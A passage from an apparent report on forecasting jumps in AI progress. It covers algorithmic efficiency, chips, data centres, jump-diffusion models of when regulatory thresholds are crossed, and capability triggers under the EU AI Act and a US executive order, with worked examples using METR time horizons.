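For a forecaster looking for jumps, the sizes of individual gains matter as much as their yearly total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. He guessed that the total was about 4x a year, which would take two 2x gains or about eight 1.2x gains. A single 10x gain equals 20 months of progress at that rate, so it would stand out.

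The post's author, who has no experience of training language models and says so, doubts the 4x. By the post's estimate, improvements to the learning algorithm since the Transformer add up to perhaps 10x, where Amodei's rate would imply thousands. The post also looks at nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. It suggests one way to split the roughly 600-fold saving:

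6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40x in seven years, or 1.7x a year, which is close to Patel and Han's result. The split is a guess, but it shows how cost can fall much more than training compute.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, appeared to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, which many people took as a sudden breakthrough in efficiency. A forecaster can test this by comparing the saving with what the existing trend would have produced. Over four months, the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of 1.4 if efficiency improves 2.7x a year, 2.2 if it improves 10x a year, and 3.9 if it improves 60x a year. Only a saving much larger than these would need an explanation beyond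 the trend.

OpenAI never published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company can calculate the saving. DeepSeek-V3's known design features suggest several useful improvements rather than one very large one. The model combines a refined mixture-of-experts design with a form of attention that needs less memory for long texts. A commenter on the forum post thought the refinements might raise the mixture-of-experts gain from 2x to 3x, a difference of 0.18 OOM. Ho thinks several-fold software progress a year, possibly with a lot of distillation, makes the catch-up much less surprising. The catch-up is better described as on trend, although the evidence is too thin to rule out a modest jump.

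Even without a jump in efficiency, a follower can eventually match a leading model's capability using less compute than a legal threshold. If the leading model needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP and efficiency grows 10x a year, another developer could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, after about six months. At 2.7x a year, this would take 13 months.

DeepSeek's efficiency did not lower the industry's use of compute either. After DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of 2024, xAI set new records for training compute with Grok-3 and Grok 4, and sales of AI chips kept growing. This fits the earlier pattern, in which developers used better methods to get more performance instead of cutting their budgets.

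### Reasoning models

Reasoning training provides stronger evidence of a jump. Ho and a colleague estimated that it produced a tenfold saving on science and mathematics benchmarks, essentially through one change of method. That equals a year of progress at Ho's overall rate, or 28 months at the older rate. The gain covers only some tasks and requires more computation per answer. The capability index showed a smaller jump at the same time, followed by faster growth.

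The change also depended on earlier scaling. Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if a model never succeeds. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pre-training had made them good enough to succeed sometimes. Ho adds that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. A method can therefore do little for years and then produce a jump once models are large enough.

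Reasoning models first reduced and then increased the compute that counts toward a legal threshold. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and all of its gains over 18 months came from post-training. GPT-4.5, the large model from the same period, was poorly received and, according to Transformer, strengthened doubts inside AI companies about scaling.

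Reinforcement learning can also push an unchanged base model over a threshold. Suppose the base model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of that and grows tenfold every four months, the rate in one estimate Epoch AI cites.

| Months | Base model (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
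| 4 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| 12 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 |

The total barely moves for four months, then passes 10^26 before the end of the ninth month. Growth this fast can't last, because another year of it would multiply the compute a thousandfold. But while it lasts, a forecaster who extrapolates from the recent total will see almost no growth just before a crossing.

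OpenAI's spending on research compute rose even as the compute used to train its flagship model fell. Nobody knows whether the industry would have spent more or less without reasoning models.

### New generations of chips

Chip performance per dollar improves in spurts. Epoch AI finds that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. Forecasters should fit trends to at least one whole generation of chips, because a trend fitted only to the flat period would have predicted almost no improvement, and one starting in mid-2024 would have predicted far too much.

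Each generation spreads gradually because buyers don't switch all at once. Suppose a dollar buys 2.7 times as much computing on the new chips as on the old ones. When the new chips make up 30% of spending, the average dollar buys

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.7 = 1.5

times as much as before, and at 60% it buys twice as much. A single product launch therefore appears in market data as a ramp lasting several quarters. For one developer that fills a new site with the latest chips, the change is more abrupt.

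At a fixed budget, doubling chip performance per dollar raises training compute by 0.30 orders of magnitude, about five months of growth at 5x a year. This is small compared with the errors in most compute estimates. Past growth in training compute already includes gains from earlier chips, so adding a separate jump for every new generation would count the same improvement twice. A forecast needs a separate term only for a generation that brings an unusually large improvement or arrives unusually early.

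Growth in chip sales slowed from about 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for H100s, to 2.5x a year since, even though computing became cheaper. Two more years at 6x would have left sales nearly six times higher than two years at 2.5x. Demand was the main cause of this change in slope, which came just before performance per dollar improved.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's speed, which adds 0.30 OOM to the EU's count for a run of the same length. A run that would have ended at 6 × 10^25 operations reaches 1.2 × 10^26. Capability for a given number of operations stays the same at best, because less exact arithmetic can make training worse.

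Using shorter numbers can speed up training only so far, because numbers can't be shorter than one bit and there are only four halvings between 16 bits and one. Even if each halving doubled the speed and training still worked, the total speedup would be 16x, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Gains from lower precision are also easy to count twice. A chip that supports lower-precision numbers has a higher advertised speed per dollar, which counts as hardware progress. The developer's engineers then have to make training work at that precision, and they may report the same gain as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei's figure of 4x a year probably includes some gains of this kind. If a switch to lower precision makes training 30% more efficient, counting it in both growth rates makes the forecast 0.11 OOM too high.

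### Data centres

Large sites produce the clearest steps in physical compute. A training run using all of Meta's planned Hyperion site would use about 2.5 times as much compute (0.39 orders of magnitude more) as a run of the same length using all of Colossus 2. At a growth rate of 5x a year, training compute would take almost seven months to increase by that much.

For a single developer, the step can be larger. Moving from an old site with 200,000 H100s to a new one with 1.5 million raises the size of the largest possible training run by 0.88 OOM. This could look like a jump on a chart of that developer's models, but anyone following the construction would have expected it.

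A threshold crossing comes some time after a site opens. Epoch AI puts the build time for a gigawatt-scale site at 2.1 years, or about 25 months. A 100-day training run and two months of testing would then put the release about 30 months after construction begins. Delays are common in large building projects, so this is closer to an earliest date than a prediction. The new capacity might also go to inference or experiments instead of one large run.

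### What can be dated in advance

Hardware advances are visible long before they affect a training run, because developers need land, power and chips and have to order them from other companies. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A radically better way of making chips would therefore probably be visible years before it changed the compute available.

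A new algorithm needs none of this. Researchers can find it in private experiments and use it in the next training run, and outsiders may learn about it only from the finished model, if at all. Even the developer may not recognise its value early, because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a scale-dependent method can look unremarkable in a small test. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

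Forecasters can still predict some of the later effects. Once a scale-dependent method is known, its gain grows with compute, and the construction schedule roughly indicates when larger runs will come. Forethought argues that larger runs also make new methods easier to find because their advantages become more obvious. If so, efficiency jumps may be more likely when physical compute is growing quickly, and a forecast that treats the two as independent would understate the chance of both happening together.

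The table assumes that developers keep their budgets unchanged, except where noted.

| Kind of advance | Effect on physical compute | Effect on capability at fixed compute | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvement in training methods | None directly | Usually less than 2x in efficiency, at any scale | Little or none |
| Scale-dependent method, such as the Transformer | None directly, but a reason to build larger models | Small for small runs, very large for large ones | None for the invention; later gains follow planned growth in compute |
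| Better data and distillation | Can fall for followers; in the EU, private synthetic data adds to the count | Large for small models, less certain for large ones | Little or none |
| Reasoning training | Fell at first for OpenAI's flagship, then can rise quickly as reinforcement learning grows | About 10x in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests | None for the first model; months for later ones |
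| New chip generation | About 0.3 OOM for a doubling in performance per dollar, spread over several quarters | None | Months or more, from product announcements and orders |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Up to 0.3 OOM each time the numbers are half as long | None, or a slight loss | Chip specifications give the earliest date; the switch itself may be secret |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | A step in the largest possible run, such as 0.39 OOM from Colossus 2 to Hyperion | None | About two years, plus the training run |

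## Adding rare jumps to the forecast

New training methods arrive with little or no warning, so forecasters have to treat them as events with some chance of happening each year. A jump-diffusion model does this by adding jumps at random times to a steady trend.

### The model

On a logarithmic scale, the model has four parts:

level after t years = start + drift × t + random movement + sum of the jumps so far

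In symbols,

X(t) = X(0) + μt + σW(t) + J1 + J2 + … + JN(t)

The drift, μ, is the smooth part of progress, in OOM a year. W(t) is Brownian motion, a standard model of random movement whose variance after t years is t, so σ is the typical size of the random movement over one year. N(t) is the number of jumps by year t. Jumps arrive independently at an average rate of L a year, so the chance of no jump in t years is e^(−Lt). Each J is the size of one jump in OOM, so a tenfold gain counts as 1.

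If jump sizes have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, then

- mean level = X(0) + (μ + Lm) × t
- variance = (σ² + L(m² + s²)) × t

Jumps add variance even when they are all the same size, because their number is uncertain. With a drift of 0.25 OOM a year, random movement with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM over one year, and tenfold jumps at a rate of 0.25 a year, the mean gain after two years is 1 OOM. The random movement contributes 0.08 to the variance and the jumps contribute 0.50, so the standard deviation is 0.76 OOM.

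These two numbers describe the forecast badly. Ignoring the random movement, the gain after two years is 0.5 OOM with 61% probability, 1.5 OOM with 30%, and 2.5 OOM or more with 9%, and none of these outcomes is close to the mean.

Models of this kind are common in finance and insurance, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses one for losses from AI catastrophes. They fit technical progress less well, because Brownian motion can fall but the best known method doesn't get worse. Erdil and colleagues point out that some processes can only rise, but these can't fit measurements that sometimes fall. A simple fix when forecasting records is to track the highest level the process has reached so far.

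### From levels to crossing dates

Mathematicians call the crossing date a first-passage time. With only drift and random movement there is an exact formula for its distribution. With jumps there usually isn't, according to *Monte-Carlo Simulations of the First Passage Time for Multivariate Jump-Diffusion Processes*, so forecasters simulate it:

1. Draw the times and sizes of the jumps.
2. Move the level forward between jumps, using the drift and random movement.
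3. Record the first date on which the level is at or above the threshold.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times. The share of runs that cross by a given date is the probability of crossing by then.

A simulation that checks the level only once a month or once a quarter gives dates that are too late. The level can rise above the threshold and fall back between two checks, as *Estimation of first passage time densities of diffusions processess through time-varying boundaries* (2013) explains. The usual correction treats the path between the checks as a Brownian bridge, which is random movement with both ends fixed:

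chance of a missed crossing = e^(−2ab / (σ² × gap between checks))

Here a and b are the distances below the threshold at the two checks. If σ is 0.2 and the level is 0.05 OOM below the threshold at two consecutive checks, the chance of a missed crossing between them is 61% for quarterly checks and 22% for monthly checks. The simulation draws any jumps first, then applies the formula to each stretch between them. *Exact simulation of the first passage time through a given level* (2021) describes a more elaborate method that avoids the error altogether.

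The correction would be a mistake for many AI forecasts. If a question resolves when a developer releases a model, a crossing can only happen on a release date, so the simulation should also draw release dates and check the level only on those dates.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer could reach some capability with its existing compute if its training methods were ten times as efficient. Suppose also that efficiency has improved by 0.5 OOM a year on average. This rate is plausible, since Tadepalli pools four estimates into a central figure equal to 0.40 OOM a year, with a range from 0.18 to 0.88.

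If progress is smooth, the developer gains the necessary 1 OOM in 1 / 0.5 = 2.0 years.

Now suppose half of the progress comes from tenfold jumps that arrive at a rate of 0.25 a year. The other half is a drift of 0.25 OOM a year, so the average is still

0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 OOM a year.

Leaving out random movement, the crossing comes at the first jump or, if there is no jump, after four years of drift:

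- chance of crossing within one year = 1 − e^(−0.25) = 22%
- median crossing date = ln(2) / 0.25 = 2.8 years
- chance of crossing only at year 4 = e^(−0.25 × 4) = 37%

| | Smooth progress | Half from tenfold jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed within six months | 0% | 12% |
| Crossed within one year | 0% | 22% |
| Crossed by the end of year 2 | 100% | 39% |
| Crossed by the end of year 3 | 100% | 53% |
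| Median | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| Mean | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |

Adding rare jumps while keeping the same average rate of progress makes the median crossing later and an early crossing much more likely. Ordinary random movement doesn't have this effect. Adding random movement of 0.2 OOM a year to the smooth version gives a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.0 years and only about a 1% chance of crossing in the first year.

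The mean crossing time is also half a year later than with smooth progress, because jumps overshoot the threshold. A jump at the end of year 2 takes efficiency to 1.5 OOM, and the extra 0.5 OOM doesn't make this crossing any earlier. On average the level ends up 0.26 OOM past the threshold, which is about half a year of progress. The overshoot still counts toward higher thresholds.

"The same average rate" can mean the same average growth of the logarithm or of the level itself, a distinction made in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A tenfold jump adds 2.3 to the natural logarithm but 900% to the level. In the example, matching the level instead of the logarithm would cut the jump rate from 0.25 to 0.064 a year, and the chance of crossing within one year from 22% to 6%. A forecaster who fitted the trend on a log scale should match the logarithm.

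In Li and colleagues' own model, AI progress speeds up AI research until, in the idealised mathematics, progress becomes infinite. The date when this happens is more uncertain if each advance is larger. With their illustrative parameters, the standard deviation of the date is about 10% of the mean if each advance improves AI by 5%, 37% if each is a doubling, and 65% if each is tenfold. They say that these calculations are not forecasts, but the pattern agrees with the simpler example, where a few large advances don't average out the way many small ones do.

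### Estimating the jump rate

The example assumed a jump rate, but there is very little data for estimating one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that fundamental breakthroughs are too rare to forecast by extrapolating past trends. A forecaster can still work out which rates are consistent with the few known cases.

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two advances that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2012 to 2023, make two events in 11 years. Bayesian estimation combines this count with a prior, a distribution that describes what the forecaster believed beforehand. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice when there is little to go on, and for a rate of this kind it amounts to adding half an event to the count. The result is a gamma distribution with

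mean rate = (2 + 0.5) / 11 = 0.23 a year

and a 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.50. The data are therefore compatible with one jump every twenty years and with one every two years.

The estimate depends almost as much on what counts as a jump. At the scale of a notable 2023 model, the Chinchilla correction was only 3.7x. If it is excluded, there is one jump in 11 years, and the estimate falls to 0.14 a year, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.36. If it is kept, extending the window to late 2026 and adding reasoning training gives three jumps in about 14 and a half years, and the estimate is 0.24 a year. That assumes developers haven't kept another jump secret since 2023.

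The next table shows the example recalculated at both ends of the interval. Average progress stays at 0.5 OOM a year, so a higher jump rate means slower drift.

| Jumps a year | Drift (OOM a year) | Crossed within one year | Median | Date if no jump comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 5% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years (89% chance) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 22% | 2.8 years | 4.0 years (37% chance) |
| 0.50 | 0 | 39% | 1.4 years | Never |

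As the jump rate rises, the chance of an early crossing rises steadily, but the median crossing date first moves later and then earlier. In the last row, where all progress comes from jumps, there is a 50% chance that a jump arrives within 1.4 years, but a 14% chance that none has arrived after four years and a 5% chance that none has after six.

A forecaster may know the smooth part of progress better than the total. If the drift is 0.25 at every jump rate, the chances of crossing within one year are the same as in the table. But at 0.05 jumps a year, the median crossing moves to year 4, and there is an 82% chance that no jump comes before then. At 0.50 jumps a year, the median is still 1.4 years, and the crossing comes by year 4 at the latest.

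Using only the central rate of 0.23 makes the forecast too confident. At that rate, the chance of no jump in four years is 40%. Averaging over the whole gamma distribution raises that chance to 46%, and raises the mean wait for the first jump from 4.4 to 7.3 years, because the lowest plausible rates imply very long waits. Li and colleagues find a more extreme version of this, in which the expected wait is infinite when the strength of their feedback loop is uncertain and could be close to zero. The runaway is still certain to happen eventually whenever the feedback is positive.

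Some jumps won't help with the capability in question. Shah and colleagues argue that when one part of a problem sees a breakthrough, the other parts often still limit overall progress. If only half of the tenfold jumps improve the capability, the rate in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.125, the chance of crossing within one year drops to 12%, and the median crossing moves to year 4. Jumps can also take effect after a delay, since the *International AI Safety Report* notes that new algorithms need work before they run well on existing hardware and software.

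### Common errors

#### Counting past jumps twice

A trend fitted to past data already includes the jumps of that period. Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3.53 OOM in 11 years is 0.32 OOM a year. The Transformer and Chinchilla account for 3.12 OOM of it, or 0.28 a year, which leaves only 0.04 a year for smooth growth. A forecaster who keeps the full trend and adds jumps of the same size and frequency counts the jumps twice and would expect 0.60 OOM a year, almost twice the actual rate.

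In the worked example, this mistake means keeping a drift of 0.5 and adding tenfold jumps at a rate of 0.25 a year. The crossing would then always come by year 2, whereas the correct calculation gives a 61% chance that it comes later.

The remedy is to subtract the expected contribution of the jumps, Lm, from the fitted trend. *Dark Speculation* calls this correction the "compensator". In the example it is 0.25 OOM a year.

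Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the steady growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete combines improvements in base models with the later arrival of reasoning training. A trend fitted without a jump term still includes such jumps, spread evenly over time, so extending it assumes that new breakthroughs will keep coming. The paper's own curves, fitted to 15 models, are too flexible to show when growth will slow, but the argument about extrapolation doesn't depend on them.

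A forecaster can also count evidence about the jump rate twice by choosing a prior with the data already in mind and then updating on that data. Erdil and colleagues call this a "double update" and warn against it. Suppose someone who knows about the Transformer and Chinchilla starts with a prior that matches the gamma distribution above, then updates on the same two events. The 90% interval narrows from 0.05–0.50 to 0.08–0.38 without any new information.

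#### Assuming that jumps are independent

Jumps may cluster, for example because larger training runs make new methods easier to find. Clustering makes both long waits and rapid sequences more likely. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be in a productive period with 0.40 jumps a year or an unproductive one with 0.10, and that the period lasts for the whole forecast. The average is still 0.25 jumps a year, but the chance of no jump in four years rises from 37% to 44%, and the chance of three or more rises from 8% to 11%.

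One jump can also make later jumps arrive sooner. In Li and colleagues' model, the arrival rate rises with capability. With their illustrative parameters, a tenfold jump makes later ones arrive about 2.5 times as fast. This barely changes the forecast for a threshold one jump away, but changes it a lot when the threshold is three jumps away.

#### Making all jumps the same size

Li and colleagues prove that, for a given mean date, the date in their model is most predictable when all advances are the same size. A forecast that assumes one standard jump size will therefore usually be too narrow.

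An alternative is to let the size in OOM follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Most jumps are then smaller than tenfold, but about one in seven is larger than a hundredfold. With the same drift and jump rate as before, the chances are:

| | All jumps tenfold | Sizes vary, same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 OOM within one year | 22% | 11% |
| Gain of 3 OOM within two years | 1.4% | 5.5% |

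Varying the size of the jumps halves the chance of crossing the nearby threshold early, because many jumps are now too small to reach it. It also makes an early crossing of the distant threshold almost four times as likely. A forecast that looks reasonable for the next threshold can therefore badly understate the risk of crossing the one after it early.

Two past jumps are too few to show which distribution is right. For Stockfish, which has 255 data points, Erdil and colleagues used stable distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution but whose other members have much fatter tails and infinite variance. The variance formula doesn't work for those members, so the forecaster has to report percentiles from a simulation. Even in the fitted Stockfish model, simulated jumps as large as the real one in 2020 were uncommon.

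### When a simpler method is enough

A jump term adds little when the trend will reach the threshold soon anyway, as with record training compute. If AlphaGo Master counts as the only tenfold jump in that record since 2010, the Jeffreys method gives a rate of about 0.09 jumps a year. At 5x growth a year, the trend rises tenfold in 17 months, and the chance of a jump in that time is 12%. Planned data centres also limit how large a jump in physical compute could be over the next two years. A trend with a wide interval, checked against those data centres, is usually good enough.

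Weighted scenarios work well when a decision depends on a few distinct possibilities. The worked example reduces to three: a jump in the first two years (39%), a jump in the next two (24%), and no jump before year 4 (37%). Using the average date within each scenario gives

0.39 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 2.9 + 0.37 × 4.0 = 2.5 years,

the same mean as the full model. A government office deciding whether to hire evaluators this year may need nothing more. The three scenarios don't give the chance of a crossing within six months, however, and the forecaster would have to redo them for every new threshold.

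Scenarios can also cover changes that a jump model leaves out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes three positions on how AI might advance beyond human level: gradual progress over years, a rapid feedback loop that compresses years into months or weeks, and persistent bottlenecks. These positions differ mainly on future growth rates. In an invented example, a forecaster assigns a 60% probability to growth of 0.5 OOM a year, 15% to 2 OOM and 25% to 0.2 OOM. A tenfold gain would then take two years, six months or five years, respectively. The weights are subjective, and readers can easily see that they are.

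Expert elicitation is most useful when there are few comparable past events. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts which forecasting methods deserved priority. The experts considered statistical methods more promising, with human judgment as a useful supplement. Only 12 people completed the final round, so this is weak evidence about the methods themselves, but combining them makes sense for jumps. Forecasters can estimate the drift from data and use expert judgment to help estimate the rate and size of jumps.

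It helps to ask experts for a rate and how much evidence they think it is worth. Suppose an expert expects one jump every ten years and gives that view the weight of five years of data. This is equivalent to half an event in five years. Combining it with the two events in 11 years gives

(0.5 + 2) / (5 + 11) = 0.16 jumps a year.

The calculation is valid only if the expert's view rests on something other than the Transformer and Chinchilla, which would be hard to ensure with anyone who works on AI.

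The full simulation is worth the effort when one forecast has to cover several thresholds, when jump sizes vary, or when the result feeds into another calculation, such as an estimate of how many models will cross a threshold.

### Testing a forecast that contains jumps

As with the backtests of model counts, a forecast's success over a few ordinary years is weak evidence about rare events. If the true rate is 0.25 jumps a year, the chance of four years without a jump is 37%. A model with no jumps gives the same quiet period a probability of 100%, so the evidence favours it by only 2.7 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 12 quiet years against a rate of 0.25 and 60 against a rate of 0.05.

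A backtest can make the jump term look useless if the fitting data ends just before a jump. Erdil and colleagues fitted their models to the first 80% of the Stockfish data and tested them on the rest. They chose 80% so that the fitting data would include the 2020 jump. With an earlier cutoff, the fitted models contained almost no jump component, and whichever model happened to allow slightly fatter tails tended to score best.

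It also takes several jumps to detect that they are becoming more frequent. Li and colleagues use an approximate formula to estimate that an ideal observer, who sees every advance and knows the starting rate, would need about eight doubling-sized advances to recognise acceleration with a 5% error rate. By then, almost nine-tenths of the expected time to the runaway would have passed.

#### Scoring intervals

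A forecaster can always capture the outcome by giving an enormous interval, so a score has to penalise width as well as misses. A standard score for 90% intervals, where lower is better, is

score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance that the outcome falls outside the interval. Suppose two forecasts of efficiency gains over the next year both include random movement of 0.2 OOM. The smooth forecast has a 90% interval from 0.17 to 0.83 OOM, while the forecast with tenfold jumps has a 90% interval from −0.05 to 1.48 OOM.

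| Outcome | Smooth forecast | Forecast with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.25 OOM, no jump | 0.66 | 1.54 |
| Gain of 1.25 OOM, one jump | 9.1 | 1.54 |

The smooth forecast scores better than the wider interval in every year without a jump, but much worse in a year with one. If these two outcomes are typical, the wider interval has the better average score when jumps come more often than about once in ten years. Comparing the two over three or four years will often identify the wrong one as better.

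An interval also doesn't show that few outcomes fall in the middle of the jump forecast. It is better to publish the probability of crossing within each of several periods, such as six months, one year, two years and four years, and to score each one.

#### Updating on a surprising result

Suppose a new model appears to be ten times as efficient as the trend predicted. The standard error of the comparison is 0.52 OOM, the same as for the noisy compute series used earlier to test for jumps. Before seeing the model, the forecaster put the chance of a tenfold jump in the past year at 20%, which corresponds to a rate of 0.23. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a jump predicts the observation than an error does:

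- prior odds = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- likelihood ratio = e^((1 / 0.52)² / 2) = 6.4
- new odds = 0.25 × 6.4 = 1.6
- probability of a jump = 1.6 / 2.6 = 61%

The result is now more likely to be a jump than an error, but the probability of a jump is only 61%. It would be 25% with the lowest jump rate in the 90% interval and 80% with the highest. A second measurement with the same result and an independent error would raise the probability from 61% to 91%. Another benchmark score for the same model would be weaker evidence if the uncertainty comes mainly from the model's estimated compute.

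This calculation assumes that the forecaster was waiting for one particular model. If the forecaster instead picked out the most surprising of 20 models released that year, there is a 43% chance that at least one would look this efficient through error alone. The likelihood ratio for the surprising model is then much lower than 6.4.

The jump rate needs updating too, and an uncertain jump can count as a fraction of an event. After another year of data, with a 61% chance that it contained a jump, the estimate is

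(2.5 + 0.61) / 12 = 0.26 a year.

If the year had passed without a surprise, the estimate would have fallen from 0.23 to 2.5 / 12 = 0.21. One year of evidence therefore barely changes the rate either way, but it changes the level much more. If the jump is real, the developer in the worked example has already crossed its threshold, and the forecaster should start the next forecast 1 OOM higher. Until it is clear whether the jump is real, the forecast should combine both starting points, with weights of 61% and 39%.

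## Forecasting when a capability threshold will be crossed

In the jump example, the developer knew exactly how much more efficient its methods had to become. Rules that depend on capability rarely specify such a number, so a forecaster has to choose one before extrapolating.

### Capability triggers in law

The EU AI Act uses its 10^25 FLOP threshold as a proxy for a capability test. Under Article 51 (as published on ai-act-law.eu), a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3 defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark or score.

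That definition doesn't specify whether to compare a developer with the leader's current model, which changes as the frontier advances, or with the best model on some fixed date. A developer that always matches the leader five months late would never qualify under the first comparison, but would qualify under the second five months after the fixed date.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A forecaster could extrapolate that count, but the annex assigns no weights to the criteria, so no single trend can predict when the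 Commission will designate a model. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, which would give forecasters a specific test to track.

The American trigger concerns a model's cyberattack skills. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

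The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But the threshold is secret. In August the government had not said which models were likely to qualify or when testing would start, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out. Semafor's *View*, citing Politico, says the vetting would cover only American developers' top models.

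### Choosing a measure

A forecaster chooses a measure of capability, links it to the legal wording, fits its trend and uses the trend to estimate when the threshold will be crossed. The best-known candidate measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and uses their successful completion times as the measure of difficulty. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. Each model gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can take the form

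chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log2(H / T)))

T is the task's length in human time, H is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an assumed k of 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as H. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

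The horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't show how long a model can run on its own. It also describes the work of someone new to a project, because the testers lack an employee's background knowledge.

Linking this measure to a law is the weakest step. Article 51 allows benchmarks as evidence, so METR's tasks are admissible, but the Act sets no number of hours that counts as "high impact". In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because software scores them automatically, none involves other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. He also considers METR's group of human testers small and biased. Models could therefore cross a threshold based on real-world harm at a very different time from one based on METR's tasks.

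### A worked example

Suppose a rule applied once a model's 50% horizon reached 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks. This line is invented. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the remaining distance is

log2(160 / 12) = 3.74 doublings.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 197 days since 2019. The first two are shorter partly because growth sped up around the time the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index changed. At these rates, going from a 12-hour time horizon to the threshold would take 333, 490 or 736 days.

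The starting level is just as uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | May 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
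| 197 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

Changing the level moves the date by 11 months in the first row and by two years in the last. If the dates in the right-hand column were correct, a model could already have crossed the threshold without METR's older tests detecting it.

The crossing date also depends on the rule's wording. If the rule required 80% reliability on 160-hour tasks, the same curve would cross the threshold 2.3 doublings later, a delay of ten months with a doubling time of 131 days. The word "month" is also ambiguous. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox starts from Claude Opus 4.6, assumes a doubling time of about seven months, and gets month-long tasks in 2029, a year later than the bottom row. His dates fit a calendar month of about 720 hours, but METR counts hours of work, so 160 hours is the closer equivalent.

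#### Whether every doubling is equally hard

The calculation treats the step from 12 to 24 hours as no harder than the step from 12 to 24 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

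This could make the recent slopes too steep. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Almost half of the doublings between them fall in Fithian's easy stretch. But growth didn't slow once models had left that stretch, so it can't explain the fast trend alone. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

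### Benchmark tasks and real work

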